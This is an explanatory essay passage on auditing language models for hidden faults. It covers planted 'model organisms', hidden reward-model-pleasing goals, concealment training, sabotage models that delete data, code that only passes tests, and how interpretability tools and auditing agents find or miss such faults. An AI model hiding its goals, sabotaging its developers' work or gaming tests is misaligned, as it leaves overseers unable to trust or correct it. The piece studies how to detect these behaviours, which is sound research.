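If the list team anticipated 30 of 100 equally serious incidents and the open team anticipated 45, that would be good evidence that lists make testers overlook failures they could have found with the same effort. If the teams anticipated about equally many but mostly different incidents, companies should use both methods. If both missed the same 60, those failures were hard to foresee with or without a list. The judges should also count false alarms, since a team could anticipate nearly every incident by predicting every disaster it could think of.

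The incidents would have to come from more than the usual databases, which rely mostly on English-language news. Otherwise, an English list would look complete because nobody had recorded the harms it missed. Complaints to companies, hospital records and reports from local organisations would help. Researchers could also use them to test Gaikwad's argument, which predicts that the missed harms will cluster in particular languages and countries. It would count against the argument if the missed harms were spread evenly, or if an automated tester using an English list found local harms as often as local people did.

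Such a study would take years, and nobody would have a complete record of what went wrong. Researchers can get a faster but more artificial answer by training a fault into a model and seeing whether testers find it.

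## Can planted faults show what researchers overlook?

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what the fault is, so they can keep it secret from auditors and measure what the auditors miss. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the mice that biologists breed to study a disease. But somebody has usually described the fault in words before training it in, which may make it easier to name than a fault that arises by itself.

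### A hidden goal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a model's answers during training, in place of human raters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused this model, describe its training in two stages. It first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The other five let the researchers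 check whether it had learned the general goal or just the 47 behaviors.

Four teams then examined the model without knowing its goal. Three could inspect its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The successful teams had several advantages, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most. An SAE helped, but the researchers had trained it on data that included the invented documents.

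Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which found the goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agent tended to stick to its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may have been mostly a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

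Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried again with tools trained only on general text. Their SAE didn't reliably help. It had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias, so an auditor who picked features by label would have found individual biases without finding their cause. A natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activity in sentences, did help agents find the goal without the training data. But the researchers had built it from a copy of the planted model, so it already contained some information from the documents.

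Agents that could search only the early training text did better than agents that could search all of it. The first group often searched for "reward model" and almost immediately found the fictional study describing the planted fault. Faults that arise on their own are seldom described in a paper the agents could find this way.

A public replication of the experiment shows how a label could hide a relevant feature. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and found one SAE feature that was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. In the original Llama, the same feature is active mostly on technical text, including chemistry, so a label based on ordinary text would probably not have revealed its link to these behaviours. They found the feature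 by ranking features by activity and reading the top 20. But they already knew the fault and ran no blind audit, so they can't say whether the feature would have helped in one.

### Success rates by tool

A single planted goal can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of that training.

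An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. With ten guesses, the agent could sometimes be right by luck. For example, an agent that always listed flattery would be right about every flattering model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
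| Raw text for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the investigator chose | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model generated varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat. Tools that read or alter a model's activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered average success by three or four percentage points.

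SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in one case. A model trained to oppose AI regulation had features about regulation and criticism of government, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs when it saw them, up from 1. With other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE found a feature labelled as the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The label was accurate and relevant, but it described the subject rather than the cheating, and the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding.

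### Checking that the fault is there

An auditor can't fairly be marked down for missing a fault that the model doesn't show. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues checked that every model displayed its behaviour more than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to smaller versions of the models, and only 7 of 13 passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen model.

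Auditors also need to be tested on models without a planted fault, because they may report one anyway. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read answers from an ordinary Llama model and tried to identify its hidden quirk, if it had one. Under two of the prompts, it correctly concluded that there was none in only about half of its attempts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and an auditor flags 90% of these and half of the others. It would flag 90 models with a fault and 450 without one, so five in six of its reports would be wrong.

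In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless ones as controls. A researcher who read the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations per model sorted all five correctly within two hours. Coin flips would sort all five correctly about 3% of the time. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur in its summary, because clear evidence from single conversations got lost among thousands of others. The researcher found many of the incriminating conversations by reading those that scored high for "bizarre" behaviour, a category broad enough to include things nobody had listed.

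This result is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and the researcher knew that the game was about sabotage. It shows that an auditor can recognise a danger that has already been named, but not whether they can discover one that hasn't.

### The traces that narrow training leaves

Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can reveal the subject of the training even when the model is reading something unrelated. They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens:

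$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\big]$$

Here $h_j$ is the activity in a middle layer at token $j$. They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into words. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary". Steering with $\bar\delta_j$ made another model, which had learned to give risky financial advice, recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke.

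An AI agent that saw these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 planted models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. The first agent could use the original model's activity for comparison, which an auditor of a new commercial model may not have.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text got better in two. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no such traces. A method could therefore do very well at finding planted faults by detecting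 a side effect of planting them.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the false facts. But in one small Llama model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs themselves, and removing a fault along with its trace doesn't make the test harder.

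### Making planted faults subtler

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these flaws come from how researchers plant faults and whether better training would fix them, as defenders of the method can argue. The researchers planted each of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to read in some models than in others.

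Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data, but this was unreliable here. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to read in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Altering part of the model's original training data, instead of adding a separate stage at the end, worked better. So did distillation, in which a clean model learns the quirk from a faulty model's answers. An investigator using an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activity, found the quirk 41% of the time in directly trained models and 16% of the time in distilled ones. These models had about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

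Realistic training doesn't always make a fault harder to find, however. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that planting a fault can damage a model's other abilities. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, they compared scores on a general knowledge test with how well one simple tool revealed the quirk. The correlation was 0.76, so the less damaged models were easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against routinely mixing in chat data, partly because it can harm the model's conversation. They prefer to average the weights of the faulty model with those of the original:

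$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{faulty}}$$

A smaller $q$ keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the fault.

All this work changes how hard planted faults are to find, but they remain easy to describe. A preference for Italian food, for example, takes a few words to state however a model acquired it. The scoring requires faults that can be described, because a judge compares the auditor's report with a written answer. A benchmark built this way therefore can't include a fault that nobody knows how to put into words, the kind that critics of legibility bias worry about most.

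### Faults that nobody planted

The obvious alternative to planting faults is to try the same tools on unintended behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search models' answers for anything unexpected and then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the range of numbers produced by a piece of code as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the code's misleading "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

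The researchers then asked a predictor model whether an edit would change the behaviour. It saw the conversation and, in some runs, could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. All three had helped in earlier tests with planted faults, but none improved the predictions here. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted fault stands out because the model's activity contains something absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural fault is often already in the prompt, and the tools rarely show how it leads to the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

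This is good evidence that success with planted faults may not carry over, though predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden goal. The rules also excluded steering and other interventions, which might have worked better.

Interpretability tools have helped researchers investigate at least one real fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from the autoencoder suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker long before it answered. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

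Finding the data strongly supports the explanation, because anyone with access can check the data without trusting the autoencoder. But the tool explained a fault that people had already noticed, and a reply in the wrong language is very easy to notice. Karvonen and colleagues add that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The case is therefore evidence that the tool helps diagnose known faults, but it provides little evidence about whether the tool can find faults that nobody has noticed.

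### A fairer test

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* supports a compromise in which researchers create test models whose faults arise from a plausible training process. One example is a model that learns to cheat for reward and then starts misbehaving in other ways. Researchers still set up the conditions, but they don't have to specify each fault in advance.

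A stricter test would use faults that arise in ordinary training. Developers could save versions of their models at several stages and let outside auditors examine them before anyone knew what was wrong. As in the proposed comparison of harm lists with open search, several teams would get equal time and file sealed reports for independent judges to score later. Each team would choose what to examine in a different way, such as by label, by ablation or at random, and would include in its report anything it had suspected or dismissed.

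As researchers found faults, others would confirm them independently. For example, they might identify the training examples that caused a fault and check that a model retrained without those examples no longer has it.

Examining old models with known faults would be quicker, but the sample would contain only faults that someone had already noticed. The stricter test has a milder form of this problem, since some faults may never be found.

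Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate counts, and auditors could try the same. If one team finds $n_1$ faults, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Estimating the total number of faults from the overlap between two teams' findings works only if the teams search independently and every fault is about equally easy to find. Suppose a model has 40 faults that are easy to name and 60 that aren't, and each team finds half of the first kind and none of the second. Each team would find 20 faults, about ten of them shared, so the estimated total would be 40. The teams would believe they had found three-quarters of the faults when they had found fewer than a third. Comparing a team that works from labels with one that never looks at them would make this error less likely.
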